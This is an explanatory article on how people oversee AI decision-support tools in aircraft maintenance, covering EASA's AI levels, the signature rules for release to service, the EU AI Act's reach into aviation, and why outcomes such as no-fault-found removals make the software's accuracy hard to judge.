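# Human oversight of AI decision support in aircraft maintenance

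## How aircraft maintenance decisions are made and where AI enters them

Aircraft maintenance is the inspection, repair and replacement work that keeps an aircraft fit to fly. Airlines and repair companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as estimating when a pump will wear out, marking possible damage in a photograph, finding a page in a manual and drafting the next day's work plan. A licensed person still signs for the result. Human oversight of AI decision support means the arrangements that let people check this software, catch its mistakes and overrule it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have examined this kind of oversight for decades, though mostly in cockpits, laboratories and hospitals. It is still unclear what will happen to the judgement of the person who signs as software does more of the searching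 and sorting in the hangar.

### One defect, from detection to signature

Some aircraft rudder panels have two thin composite skins around a honeycomb core. Water can seep into some of the core's cells while the panel still looks fine from outside.

The first decision is whether to inspect the aircraft, and in Europe the continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) makes it. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, the CAMO determines what maintenance an aircraft needs, when, by whom and to what standard, and an approved maintenance organisation typically performs it. The planner at the CAMO works largely from fixed schedules based on counts such as flights, flight hours and calendar time. A pilot's report can also start the process, as can an alert from a health monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to track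 the aircraft's components for deterioration. If this panel has no sensor, a scheduled inspection will reveal the water in it.

The inspector then uses non-destructive testing, which looks for hidden damage without harming the part. One suitable method for a honeycomb panel is thermography. The inspector warms the panel and photographs it with an infrared camera in a cooler room. Wet cells store and conduct heat differently from dry ones, so they stand out in the image. Reading the image takes skill, and inspectors qualify only for particular methods on particular kinds of structure. A patch in the image might be water or an old repair. The inspector checks the repair history and the damage size that the handbook allows at that spot, then reaches one of three conclusions set out by EASA: the structure has no defect, it has only allowable damage, or it needs a deeper inspection or a repair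 before the aircraft returns to service.

Certifying staff, the licensed people authorised to sign that maintenance was done properly, can defer a defect for a set period if they judge from approved limits that it does not seriously endanger the flight. A broken reading light can usually wait, but an area of water in a rudder that exceeds the allowable size needs repair before the aircraft flies again. A mechanic follows the repair instructions to open the panel, deal with the wet core and close the panel again. Somebody then checks the work. For safety-critical tasks, this includes an independent inspection by a qualified person who did not perform the task. Finally, certifying staff sign the release to service, which allows the aircraft to fly.

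The planner schedules inspections, the inspector judges the findings, the mechanic decides how to carry out the repair within the instructions, and the certifying staff decide whether the aircraft can be released to service. On a night shift at an outstation, one licensed engineer may do the last three jobs alone. Other countries use other titles for much the same work.

### Four kinds of software support

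Failure prediction is the oldest use of AI in aircraft maintenance. In Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI’s Potential, Limits For MRO* (2026), Alice Belcher, head of predictive engineering at Delta Air Lines' maintenance arm, Delta TechOps, said that machine learning had been part of its normal workflow for almost a decade (MRO stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul). Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* gives the example of a slight rise in engine vibration or a gradual change in hydraulic pressure. Neither would trigger action on its own, but a model that has processed the histories of similar aircraft may match the pattern to one that appeared before a part failed. Maintenance staff can then replace the part during planned downtime.

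Delta's system is in use, but figures for what such systems achieve are harder to find and tend to come from the companies selling them. The Pioneer's *GE Aerospace taps AI to cut engine maintenance turnaround time* (2026) reports that GE Aerospace executives credit AI-based forecasting with cutting engine maintenance by about five days, but it gives no starting figure. Boeing lists its existing Airplane Health Management product alongside Dataliner, a new platform that pools data across a fleet. The promise of earlier warning in AviationPros' *Boeing Announces New AI-Powered Platform for Aircraft Data Management, Simplifying Maintenance* also comes from Boeing itself. In every case, the prediction is only an input, and the CAMO remains responsible for deciding what work the aircraft needs.

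At the inspector's stage, AI detects damage in images. Drones photograph the outside of the aircraft, and software marks the places that deserve a closer look. Donecle, a company in Toulouse, makes one such drone, the Iris GVI (general visual inspection), which flies a fixed grid over the surface and takes up to 600 photographs. AviationPros' *AkzoNobel Highlights New Drone-Based Inspection Tool for Aircraft Paint Maintenance* describes a version sold by the paint maker AkzoNobel, in which software flags visible wear in the coating and technicians decide when to repaint.

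The South American airline LATAM already uses Donecle's drones and reports that inspections fell from around eight hours to 40 minutes, according to CAPA's *Air Europa and Donecle partner to deploy automated aircraft inspection drones*. This figure doesn't measure how many dents the drones found that a person on a platform would have missed, or the reverse. Japan Airlines is testing accuracy more directly by comparing the results of its conventional visual inspections with the drone's images under real hangar conditions, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les drones d’inspection de Donecle s’essaient à la flotte de Japan Airlines* (2026). Lightning-strike checks and regular paint monitoring are planned for later phases. Until the results of such comparisons are published, the case for image tools in the hangar rests mostly on time saved.

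EASA's illustrative example, which does not describe a product in service, is a thermography tool much like the one the wet rudder panel would call for. The tool would mark suspicious areas, classify the damage by type and severity, and show the allowable damage size, which the inspector now looks up by hand. EASA believes such software could make inspection quality more consistent, since much maintenance happens at night and human attention varies over the day. Each version of the tool would be used only for the structures, materials and defects it was trained on, much as an inspector's qualification has limits. The user would train the tool on samples defined by the aircraft manufacturer and would then have to show that it classifies all of them correctly. The inspector would still make the final decision and sign off the inspection. Military Aerospace likewise reports that, in present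 practice, experienced inspectors remain responsible for judging whether the aircraft is airworthy.

Acceptance of AI also varies with the kind of inspection. Stephen Snyder, who runs the aviation investment firm SKY VC, said at an industry conference in April 2026 that regulators may not yet be comfortable handing AI borescope inspections, in which an inspector feeds a thin camera into an engine. He suggested first using the same technology to document the condition of leased engines when they change hands, where a mistake costs money but doesn't endanger anyone.

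The third kind of support is search. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can search manuals and past fault reports to answer a question asked in ordinary words. Delta's technicians already use AI to find information. AirPro News' *webAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search to 20 Minutes* (2026) relays the software company webAI's claim that its Frontline product, which searches a 34,000-page manual set on a tablet without an internet connection, cuts search time for an engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes. These are the vendor's own figures and not a sound basis for planning shifts. Related tools read documents into a maintenance system. MRO-PRO, which has a contract to supply line-maintenance software to Airhub Aviation, is adding a function that extracts information from work packages, according to AviationPros' *MRO-PRO Announces New Line Maintenance Improvement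 Contract with Airhub Aviation*.

Search results usually go straight to the mechanic who asked for them, whereas a planner reviews work plans and an inspector reviews damage assessments. The mechanic approves a search result by acting on it. If the software retrieves the torque value for the wrong engine variant, the mechanic has to notice the error by reading the source page, or a later check has to catch it.

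Software agents, the fourth kind, carry out a series of steps toward a goal. Delta has one that finds the purchase order for a warranty claim, reads the relevant log pages in the maintenance system and assembles the claim, so that the airline's warranty specialists can spend more time negotiating. No airworthiness decision depends on the output, so warranty claims are a fairly safe place to start using agents.

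Planning tools are more directly involved in work on the aircraft. Some are full agents, while others are mainly optimisers, which compare many possible schedules. On 28 May 2026, International Airlines Group (IAG), the parent company of Aer Lingus, announced that the airline was rolling out a planning tool called AISmartPlan after a three-month trial. It combines flight schedules, aircraft availability and staffing limits to assign engineers to aircraft, and planners can drag and drop assignments to change the plan. Aer Lingus's planning manager says in the announcement that work which took hours each day now takes minutes (IAG, 2026). The announcement does not give the share of plans that planners change, or how much of that time they spend checking. Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* (2026) adds that in 2025 the group had already deployed a tool of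 its own, which assesses millions of scenarios and suggests a maintenance programme for a particular engine.

Alaska Airlines (2026) is deploying a comparable platform, Tailsight, that planners use to generate, compare and refine plans. The airline has also invested in Tailsight's maker, so its enthusiasm is not impartial.

*Transforming Aircraft MRO with Agentic AI and Context Engineering* (Abburu, 2026) describes the most ambitious design. Several agents share one record of the aircraft's condition. One interprets repair manuals, another evaluates how severe the damage is, and another communicates with the manufacturer. In the wet panel case, software would do much of what the inspector did with a handbook. People keep the compliance sign-off and the final approvals. The improvements in downtime and speed that Abburu reports are the developers' own claims.

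### Approving each step or watching the results

All these examples keep a person in charge, but that person's daily work can be quite different. In step-by-step approval, a person accepts or rejects each action or recommendation before it takes effect. In outcome monitoring, a person reviews results, trends and exceptions instead of approving each action or recommendation.

Engineers and policy writers often use three terms to distinguish step-by-step approval from outcome monitoring. A person *in the loop* must act before the system's output has any effect, which is step-by-step approval. A person *on the loop* watches a system that proceeds without waiting, and can step in. *Over the loop* is the least precise term. Some writers use it to mean the same as on the loop, while others use it for someone further back who sets goals and limits and looks at overall performance. On the loop and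 over the loop are both forms of outcome monitoring. EASA has its own numbered levels of AI, based on how much of the task and the authority passes to the machine.

It helps to ask what the person overseeing the AI approves. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. These terms are their own working vocabulary for AI systems in general, but they suit aircraft maintenance well. "This bay has probably started to corrode" is a prediction, and "Inspect it in March" is a recommendation. Entering the March inspection in the schedule is a decision, and the inspector's carrying it out is execution.

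EASA's other example, a corrosion model for the CAMO, shows how one tool can run under either form of oversight. Today most operators inspect for corrosion at fixed intervals across a whole fleet. The model would estimate the risk at each location in each aircraft, using where the aircraft has flown, the rainfall and pollutants there, the de-icing fluids applied to it, findings on other aircraft and even its cargo (EASA raises seafood as a possible factor). High-risk areas would be inspected earlier and low-risk areas later.

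In the first version, the model only informs the planner. It might produce a weekly report on every area, and the planner decides, area by area, whether to move an inspection. This is step-by-step approval, because no date changes without the planner's agreement. At the other extreme, EASA describes a version that schedules the inspections automatically, with no human involvement at the CAMO. It could use the same model and data, but a planner responsible for it could only monitor outcomes, such as how many inspections found corrosion, how bad it was, and which aircraft differ noticeably from the rest.

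A setting between the two is easy to misjudge. EASA notes that the tool could send a warning only when an area passes a chosen threshold, and compares the choice between reports and warnings to the choice between a gauge and a warning light in the cockpit. A planner who receives only warnings approves or rejects each one, which resembles step-by-step approval, but no human reviews the areas below the threshold, which the model has in effect classified as fit to wait. EASA rightly observes that people can always inspect an aircraft without a request from the system, but they would need a reason to do so, and the absence of a warning does not give them one.

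The same choice is coming to tools already in service. According to an IAG announcement, planners at Aer Lingus can adapt what AISmartPlan proposes, but the founder of the company that makes it says the goal has always been to fully automate maintenance planning.

### How the software can be wrong

A *miss* is a real defect that the tool does not flag, such as water in a rudder panel that the software has marked as clean. A *false alarm* is a flag where there is no defect. If engineers set the tool to react to fainter signs, it will usually miss fewer defects but raise more false alarms. A stricter setting usually has the opposite effect. A false alarm wastes an inspector's time and may lead a mechanic to open a panel that was better left shut. A miss can matter far more, because many inspections exist to find damage before it grows to a critical size.

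The *base rate* is the share of inspected items or monitored flights in which a defect is present. If 4 panels in every 1,000 contain water, the base rate is 0.4 per cent, and a useless tool that marked every panel as clean would be 99.6 per cent accurate. A claim that an inspection tool is "99 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows how rare the defects were and which kind of error made up the other 1 per cent.

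People are supposed to catch these errors, but three human problems make this harder. The first is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. EASA warns that inspectors who are very confident in an image tool may check less thoroughly where it shows no defect. The second is monitoring fatigue, in which people detect less during long or uneventful monitoring, a greater risk when there is seldom anything to find. The third is that people who no longer work through faults themselves can lose track of what is happening and, over time, lose the skill to diagnose faults. Ryan Kee, head of technical operations at the American regional airline CommuteAir, raised a similar concern in Aviation Week, asking how staff would recognise wrong information if the tool's answers were all they had ever known.

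## What the rules require of the human who signs

The European and American rules governing the release signature are older than the AI tools now being introduced in aircraft maintenance. They allow software that predicts, searches and recommends, but they require a person to take responsibility at certain points. This requirement limits how far an airline can move from step-by-step approval to outcome monitoring.

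### Tasks, signatures and release

The main European law is Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 on continuing airworthiness, which means keeping an aircraft fit to fly after it enters service. Its annexes include Part-CAMO for the organisations that manage continuing airworthiness (CAMOs), Part-145 for the organisations that maintain airliners, and Part-66 for the licences of certifying staff.

According to EASA, the regulation assumes a conventional, task-based way of working. Planners divide maintenance into manageable tasks. Someone works on the aircraft at a defined time, completes the task and signs it off. A person then releases the aircraft by an explicit act and signature. In the wet rudder panel case, the thermography inspection and the repair are separate tasks, and someone has to close each one before certifying staff can sign the release.

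Under point 145.A.50 of Part-145, certifying staff issue the certificate of release to service after verifying that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, using the right maintenance data, and that there are no non-compliances known to endanger flight safety. They don't repeat the work to verify it. In a large hangar check, the person who signs for the whole aircraft relies on licensed colleagues who have confirmed the tasks in their own trades, and on the records of those tasks.

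The American rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces, work similarly. Under Part 43 of the federal aviation regulations, the person who approves maintenance work signs the record and adds their certificate number. The signature approves the aircraft for return to service only with respect to that work. Section 121.709 also requires airlines to prepare an airworthiness release or log entry before the aircraft flies. The signatory certifies that the work followed the airline's manual, that authorised people inspected every item that needed inspection, that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy, and that, with respect to the work performed, the aircraft is in condition for safe operation. The person who did a job may not also perform the required inspection of it.

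Both sets of rules depend on what people know. If an image tool marks the wet panel as clean and the inspector agrees, the certifying engineer can sign in good faith, with every record in order, while the aircraft still has water in its rudder. A signature confirms that qualified people followed the procedure and found no reason to withhold release. It can't make up for a defect that the search missed, and software is now taking over that search.

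### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how the software and the user share authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other's approval. The table lists the six levels in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

| Level | EASA's name | User's authority | Maintenance example |
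|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Full | Software marks suspicious patches in a thermography image, or forecasts when a pump will wear out |
| 1B | Human assistance | Full | Software offers a planner three dates for an inspection, and the planner picks one |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Full | Software moves inspections in the schedule by itself, and the planner can check and reverse every move |
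| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Partial | Software and a mechanic trace a fault together; the software decides on and runs some electronic tests, and the two swap tasks as results come in |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Limited, upon alerting | Software schedules inspections for a whole fleet, and the planner steps in when an alert calls for it |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Not applicable | Software schedules inspections with no planner involved |

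Level 1A includes tools that make predictions, because EASA counts prediction as a way of augmenting what the user perceives. A tool is Level 1B if it helps someone choose between courses of action, even if the only choice is to accept or amend its proposal. At Level 2 the software itself decides or acts. At Level 2B, unlike 2A, the software takes over some of the authority, shares a picture of the situation with the user and can change who does what in real time. At Level 3A the user can override the software only where safety requires it.

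EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors. It covers software that gathers and analyses information but has no direct interaction with a user and no link to a decision. A program that tidied old sensor records for an archive might qualify. Few of the tools on sale to airlines would qualify, because their makers advertise them as decision aids.

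A developer has to classify a system by the highest level it can reach and, when in doubt, assume the higher level. The level doesn't change from day to day, so a planning tool that can alter the schedule by itself would be a Level 2 system even at an airline whose planners approve each change. EASA also tells developers to look at the whole task that the user and the software share rather than split it into small functions, because some of those functions may be ones that nobody was meant to supervise.

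These levels don't line up neatly with step-by-step approval and outcome monitoring. Level 1 looks like step-by-step approval, since the person makes the decision. Level 2A is less clear, because EASA gives the user full authority there on the basis that the user has the *ability* to cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. If the software moves 400 inspections in a week and the planner looks at ten of them, the planner still has full authority in EASA's sense but in practice is monitoring outcomes. Something similar can happen even at Level 1, as when the corrosion tool sends a warning only above a threshold and the results for other areas go unread. The AI level is therefore a reasonable guide to what a person is allowed to stop, but a poor one to what that person has looked at.

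In maintenance, EASA applies the scheme only to systems that support the scheduling or performance of tasks meant to detect or prevent unsafe conditions in time, or tasks that could create an unsafe condition if done badly. Crack detection clearly qualifies, but Delta's agent for warranty claims does not. Issue 02 covers only machine learning models that don't change after approval. It groups large language models with hybrid techniques, which EASA left to later issues, so the tools that answer mechanics' questions from the manual were among the less settled cases.

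### Where the signature limits the software

In the same concept paper, EASA assesses how each level would affect the maintenance rules. It expects Level 1 to have no impact on Regulation 1321/2014, because the regulation already covers software and test equipment in general terms and a person still closes every activity and releases the aircraft.

EASA says Level 2 "may require more attention". People would have to oversee what the system does and also sign off its work. EASA thinks this may be possible under the present regulation, but that it may restrict what the systems can do. Suppose an inspection robot decides by itself which parts of a wing to scan, scans them and records the results. Someone has to sign that the inspection was done properly. If they can't tell what the robot covered and how well, they have no sound basis for signing. The operator can make the robot's work easier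 to check, or give the robot less to do.

For the certification of aircraft and their equipment, EASA expects no rule changes for Levels 1A, 1B or 2A, and considers new guidance necessary only from Level 2B. For maintenance, it raises the question of whether the rules need to change for all of Level 2. The difference seems to come from the signature. A certification authority approves a design once and can examine the evidence at length, whereas a licensed engineer signs for one aircraft, often at night, with a departure time approaching.

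Level 3 doesn't fit the current regulation at all. EASA says it would require major changes to the rules, because people would no longer explicitly demonstrate that an aircraft is airworthy and release it. Instead, systems would withdraw an aircraft from service when they detected that it was not airworthy.

At present, an aircraft in maintenance stays on the ground until somebody declares it fit. If the system instead decided when to withdraw an aircraft, the aircraft would keep flying until the system flagged a problem, so a missed defect or a failed sensor could look like good health. The argument for this is that continuous monitoring might detect deterioration between inspections, weeks after someone signed for the aircraft. The case depends on how rarely the system misses a dangerous fault and whether it reports its own failures. A person who looks only at trends across the fleet would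 struggle to judge either for a single aircraft.

Even if Europe wanted to make that change, it could not do so alone. EASA points out that only about a dozen states certify the design of large aeroplanes, while more than a hundred register aircraft and are responsible for the rules for maintaining them. An airliner that changes hands may move from one system to another, and a lessor needs maintenance records that the next country will accept.

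On 3 June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA (2026) says it completes the planned technical scope, with guidance on Level 3, reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (software that works from explicit rules and knowledge). It covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August.

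The draft doesn't remove the requirement for a signature, because a concept paper can't amend a regulation. EASA describes these papers as early guidance and groundwork for later rules. An airline that wanted a system to withdraw aircraft in place of human release would still need the European Commission to change Regulation 1321/2014. That regulation is also under revision for other reasons. EASA's *NPA 2025-12(B)* (2025) contains 442 pages of proposed amendments and supporting guidance, and EASA took comments on it until the end of April 2026. Some of the wording that AI rules must fit may therefore change before those rules arrive.

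### Checking the output or proving the tool

Tool qualification is formal evidence that a tool works well enough for people to rely on its output. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific directors, EASA set out when an AI tool used by an approved organisation should need it. The tool may not need qualification if the organisation fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff use unverified outputs for work that affects safety, EASA expects the tool to be qualified, and a higher risk calls for stricter qualification.

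Developers of conventional avionics software already follow a similar, sensible principle that a tool needs no certification if a person checks all of its output. But checking "fully" and "independently" is demanding, and staff in a busy hangar will be tempted to interpret those words loosely.

The first difficulty is the word "fully". If a tool reads images of 1,000 panels and marks 30 for attention, and an inspector examines only those 30, nobody has verified the other 970 results. Those results are outputs too, since each amounts to a judgement that the panel is clean. To meet the condition, the inspector would have to read all 1,000 images, which would remove most of the time saved, so an operator could hardly have both the saving and the exemption. The problem is subtler with search tools. A mechanic who opens the source page has verified the torque value on the screen, but not that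 the search found every service bulletin that applies.

EASA doesn't define "independently" in the paper. An inspector who sees the tool's mark before looking at the image has at least been given a hint, and experiments on automation bias suggest that such hints affect judgment. In the same paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An authority that took this seriously would want evidence that the inspector's check catches errors before accepting it as a reason to skip qualification.

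The principle is EASA's advice to other regulators, not yet a rule that an airline could invoke. Issue 02 offers maintenance organisations only a short note that new equipment should be qualified and calibrated. It adds that fields without guidance on an initial safety assessment, including maintenance, should get an AI-specific method through the agency's rulemaking. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists a separate workstream for 2024 to 2027, "Trustworthy AI tools", from which more may come.

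### The rules EASA is writing

EASA is making the rules in two stages. On 10 November 2025 it published general specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft issued for comment. A further proposal is meant to connect these specifications to the existing rules for each field. An approved maintenance organisation would not know which specifications apply to its tools until then.

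According to EASA's announcement, carried in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes human-centred design and explainability in operation as key elements, so that operators understand a system's limits and can step in safely when needed. Explainability here means giving users usable information about how the system reached its output.

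Other parts of the proposal affect oversight less directly. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records once a system is in use. A CAMO that monitors outcomes would need much the same data. The proposal also rules out, for now, systems that keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. This helps the people who supervise the system, because what they learn about its weak points should remain true until someone tells them about an update.

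Issue 02, which EASA wrote partly as a basis for the rules, gives a more concrete idea of the human-factors requirements EASA has in mind. A developer should identify the users and their roles, responsibilities and assumed training, and should involve users' representatives in design and testing. The system should tolerate users' errors and give users a chance to notice them. It should also be able to diagnose its own failures and present the relevant information. These objectives apply to the applicant, usually the developer. They deal more with how to build the tool than with how many images one inspector can read properly in a shift, which remains largely a matter for the maintenance organisation.

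The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the approach. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority, and it cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It named maintenance among the fields where AI should meet the same certification standards as any other system. Its position is compatible with Level 1 but not with Level 2B, where the user keeps only partial authority. EASA responds by grading the requirements by authority and safety impact, and by initially limiting how critical the systems may be.

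An airline buying a tool today can't design its oversight around the final text of the rules, because progress on them has been slow. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, but as of 10 September EASA had not yet responded to them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA had also not yet issued the field-by-field proposal it had planned for 2026.

### How the EU AI Act reaches the hangar

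Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming it. In aircraft maintenance, one difficulty is that a provider can warn an inspector about over-reliance, but the employer controls the workload and shift pattern that encourage it.

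Article 14 of the *EU AI Act* doesn't apply directly to aviation products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restated which parts of the Act apply to high-risk systems in products under certain sectoral laws, including aviation law, and Article 14 isn't among them. Article 14 can still influence aviation rules through Article 108, which requires the Commission to take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, including Article 14, when it makes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components.

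The Commission therefore has the duty to take Article 14 into account, and that duty affects airlines only through any aviation rules that follow. Those rules can cover maintenance, because Article 108 amends Article 17 of the aviation Basic Regulation, under which the Commission makes airworthiness rules, including changes to Regulation 1321/2014. The Omnibus inserted the same instruction in seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. These instructions cover only Section 2, so they leave out the Act's rule, in Section 3, that organisations using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority.

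It is harder to tell whether a particular maintenance tool counts, because the instruction concerns only "safety components". The Omnibus redefined a safety component as a component of a product or of an AI system that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not have a safety function.

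Under that wording, a tool that only shortens the search for a hangar slot is probably not a safety component. A tool that looks for cracks clearly has a safety purpose, but it runs on a tablet in the hangar, and it is debatable whether it is a component of the aircraft or of any other product. Under the Omnibus, the provider determines the intended purpose and could describe the same crack detector as "inspector assistance". That description shouldn't settle the matter alone, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. Aviation's own definitions won't settle it either, because the Commission's draft guidelines, as reported by the law firm Arthur Cox, give "safety component" its own meaning under the Act, independent of sectoral law.

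EASA doesn't seem to be waiting for lawyers to settle whether the Act requires human oversight of maintenance tools. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, lists CAMOs and maintenance organisations among those affected. On its page for NPA 2025-07, EASA says the framework should serve the fields that Article 108 identifies and allow AI to spread to other fields later. Aviation rules could thus apply Article 14's ideas to maintenance tools even if lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't require it.

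Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, but Article 14 binds nobody in a hangar until aviation rules incorporate it. The high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. This date is therefore not a deadline for aviation in the same sense as for other products, though it is sometimes taken as the deadline for all of them. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have AI rules for machinery in application by that date, while its aviation provisions set no date and only describe what the Commission must consider when it adopts such rules.

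Some parts of the Act can apply directly to a maintenance company. The AI literacy provision, which the Omnibus softened, requires companies that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. An airline that gives its mechanics a manual-search tool should expect this duty to apply. The Act's employment provisions classify as high-risk any system intended to assign work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Software that matched engineers to aircraft by licence and availability alone would probably not be high-risk, but a version that ranked them by past speed might be. The high-risk rules apply to such employment systems from 2 December 2027.

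### The FAA on AI and health monitoring

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes to move step by step, gaining experience where the risk is lower. It also asks engineers not to personify AI. The software is a tool that must meet requirements, and responsibility stays with people. The roadmap is a plan and doesn't change Part 43 or section 121.709, so a mechanic who uses an AI forecast signs under the same rules as one who doesn't.

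For health monitoring, American practice has a more exact concept, maintenance credit. The FAA's helicopter guidance in Advisory Circular 29-2C uses "credit" to mean approval for a monitoring system to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practice. An operator might, for example, stop opening a gearbox at fixed intervals because vibration data will show when it needs attention. To get credit, the applicant has to justify the whole chain, from the gearbox sensor through the ground software to the instruction the mechanic follows, with stronger evidence where a missed fault would be more serious.

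Without credit, the alert is extra information, and the operator carries out the scheduled inspection whatever the software shows. If a warning is missed, someone can still find the worn part during that inspection. Once the operator has credit and drops the inspection, it can no longer catch a missed warning, and the engineer who signs the next release will have no gearbox inspection task card to check.

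## What a supervisor can learn from outcomes

When an operator relies on software to monitor a gearbox instead of opening it at fixed intervals, the main evidence about the software is what happens to gearboxes afterwards. A supervisor who no longer approves each recommendation has to infer from removed parts, inspection findings and failures in service whether the software is still sound. Supervisors of other tools monitored through outcomes face the same difficulty.

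### How results come back

A tool that forecasts when hydraulic pumps will wear out might, for example, recommend replacing a pump. Mechanics then replace it, or the planner defers the job. The result, which comes weeks or months later, can be a workshop report on the old pump, a pilot's complaint or more flights without trouble. The supervisor compares such results with what a sound tool should produce, then leaves the tool alone, restricts its use or calls in the developer.

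*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight in general as a feedback loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and watch what their intervention changes. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm. Outcome monitoring is mostly systemic. A supervisor who spots a pattern of pumps the software failed to flag can have it retrained, but only after those pumps have failed.

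In the same framework, monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems, and all three can happen in maintenance. The workshop report may be with a repair company, the pilot's complaint in the aircraft's log and the alert history with the software vendor, so somebody has to match them by aircraft, date and serial number.

How long a mistake takes to show depends on the decision. If planning software sends an engineer without the right licence to an aircraft, staff find out that evening. A worn pump left in place may fail within weeks, while corrosion under a floor may take years to become serious. Meanwhile the software keeps making recommendations of the same quality, unless the developer has replaced it with a new version. In that case, a failure in June may be evidence about software that the airline stopped using in April.

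### Parts removed before they fail

If the tool warns that a pump will fail within 50 flights and mechanics replace it, the supervisor sees no failure, whether the warning was correct or the pump would have lasted another 2,000 flights. Statisticians call this censoring, because removing the pump prevents anyone from observing when it would have failed. Few pumps would fail under a tool that recommended new ones every month, so a low failure count means little unless the supervisor also knows how many healthy pumps the airline removed.

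Inspecting a removed pump in the workshop can help show whether the forecast of its failure was right. Heavy wear supports the forecast, although it doesn't show when the pump would have failed. Often the workshop tests a removed part and finds nothing wrong with it. The industry calls this *no fault found*, which ARINC's *Guidelines for the Reduction of No Fault Found (NFF)* (2008) define as a removal for reasons that the maintenance process can't verify, in the workshop or elsewhere.

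No-fault-found events are common in electronics. According to Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1*, most avionics engineers put the rate for any given system at 30 to 50 per cent. Hardeman's FlightGlobal report on a September 1995 airline meeting put the rate for removed avionics units at 38 per cent for British Airways, at a cost of £34 million a year, and at more than 50 per cent for Thai Airways. Pelham (2020), in *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, gives a lower range of 7 to 20 per cent, depending on the method of estimation. This doesn't contradict the higher figures, because it covers maintenance work orders of all kinds, many of which don't involve sending an electronic unit to a workshop.

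These rates mostly describe removals that followed a crew report or a built-in test. They are weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are, but they show how hard it is to judge any recommendation by what the workshop finds.

A part that passes its test may still be faulty. Pelham explains that either the original report was mistaken, or the fault was real and the maintainers missed it. In the second case, a faulty part goes back into service. The usual paperwork makes this easy. In the process Khan and colleagues describe, the workshop finds no fault, tags the part as serviceable and returns it to stock, where it can be fitted to another aircraft.

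Hockley and Lacey (2017), in *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force*, interviewed more than 70 maintainers from seven aircraft fleets and heard several reasons why workshop tests miss real faults. Ground tests don't reproduce the vibration, temperature and altitude of flight, and a unit tested by itself doesn't receive signals from the rest of the aircraft. Some "rogue units" have intermittent faults that no repair attempt fixes. If software flags such a unit and the workshop passes it, a supervisor may record a correct warning as a false alarm.

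### The software, the work or the part

A bad result may come from the software's advice, from the way people carried out the work, or from the part itself. Khan and colleagues list several causes of fault-free removals, including short turnaround times, poor debriefs from aircrew, inaccurate manuals, little use of maintenance history, pressure on workshops, tests that don't cover enough, and loose connectors. Most of these could lead to a bad result even when the software's recommendation was good.

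Good results are just as hard to attribute. Maintainers told Hockley and Lacey that people quite often change several units at once to get an aircraft back into service sooner. Suppose a diagnostic tool identifies a faulty pressure sensor, and a mechanic who is short of time replaces the sensor, the pump and the control unit together. The fault disappears and the tool's diagnosis looks correct, although the real cause might have been the pump, or a loose plug that the mechanic pushed back in during the work.

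Parts shortages cause the reverse error. On fleets without enough spares, maintainers tended to change whatever was in stock. If the tool correctly identifies a faulty sensor but only a control unit is in stock, the mechanic may fit the control unit instead. The fault will then return, and the supervisor may count the tool's diagnosis as wrong.

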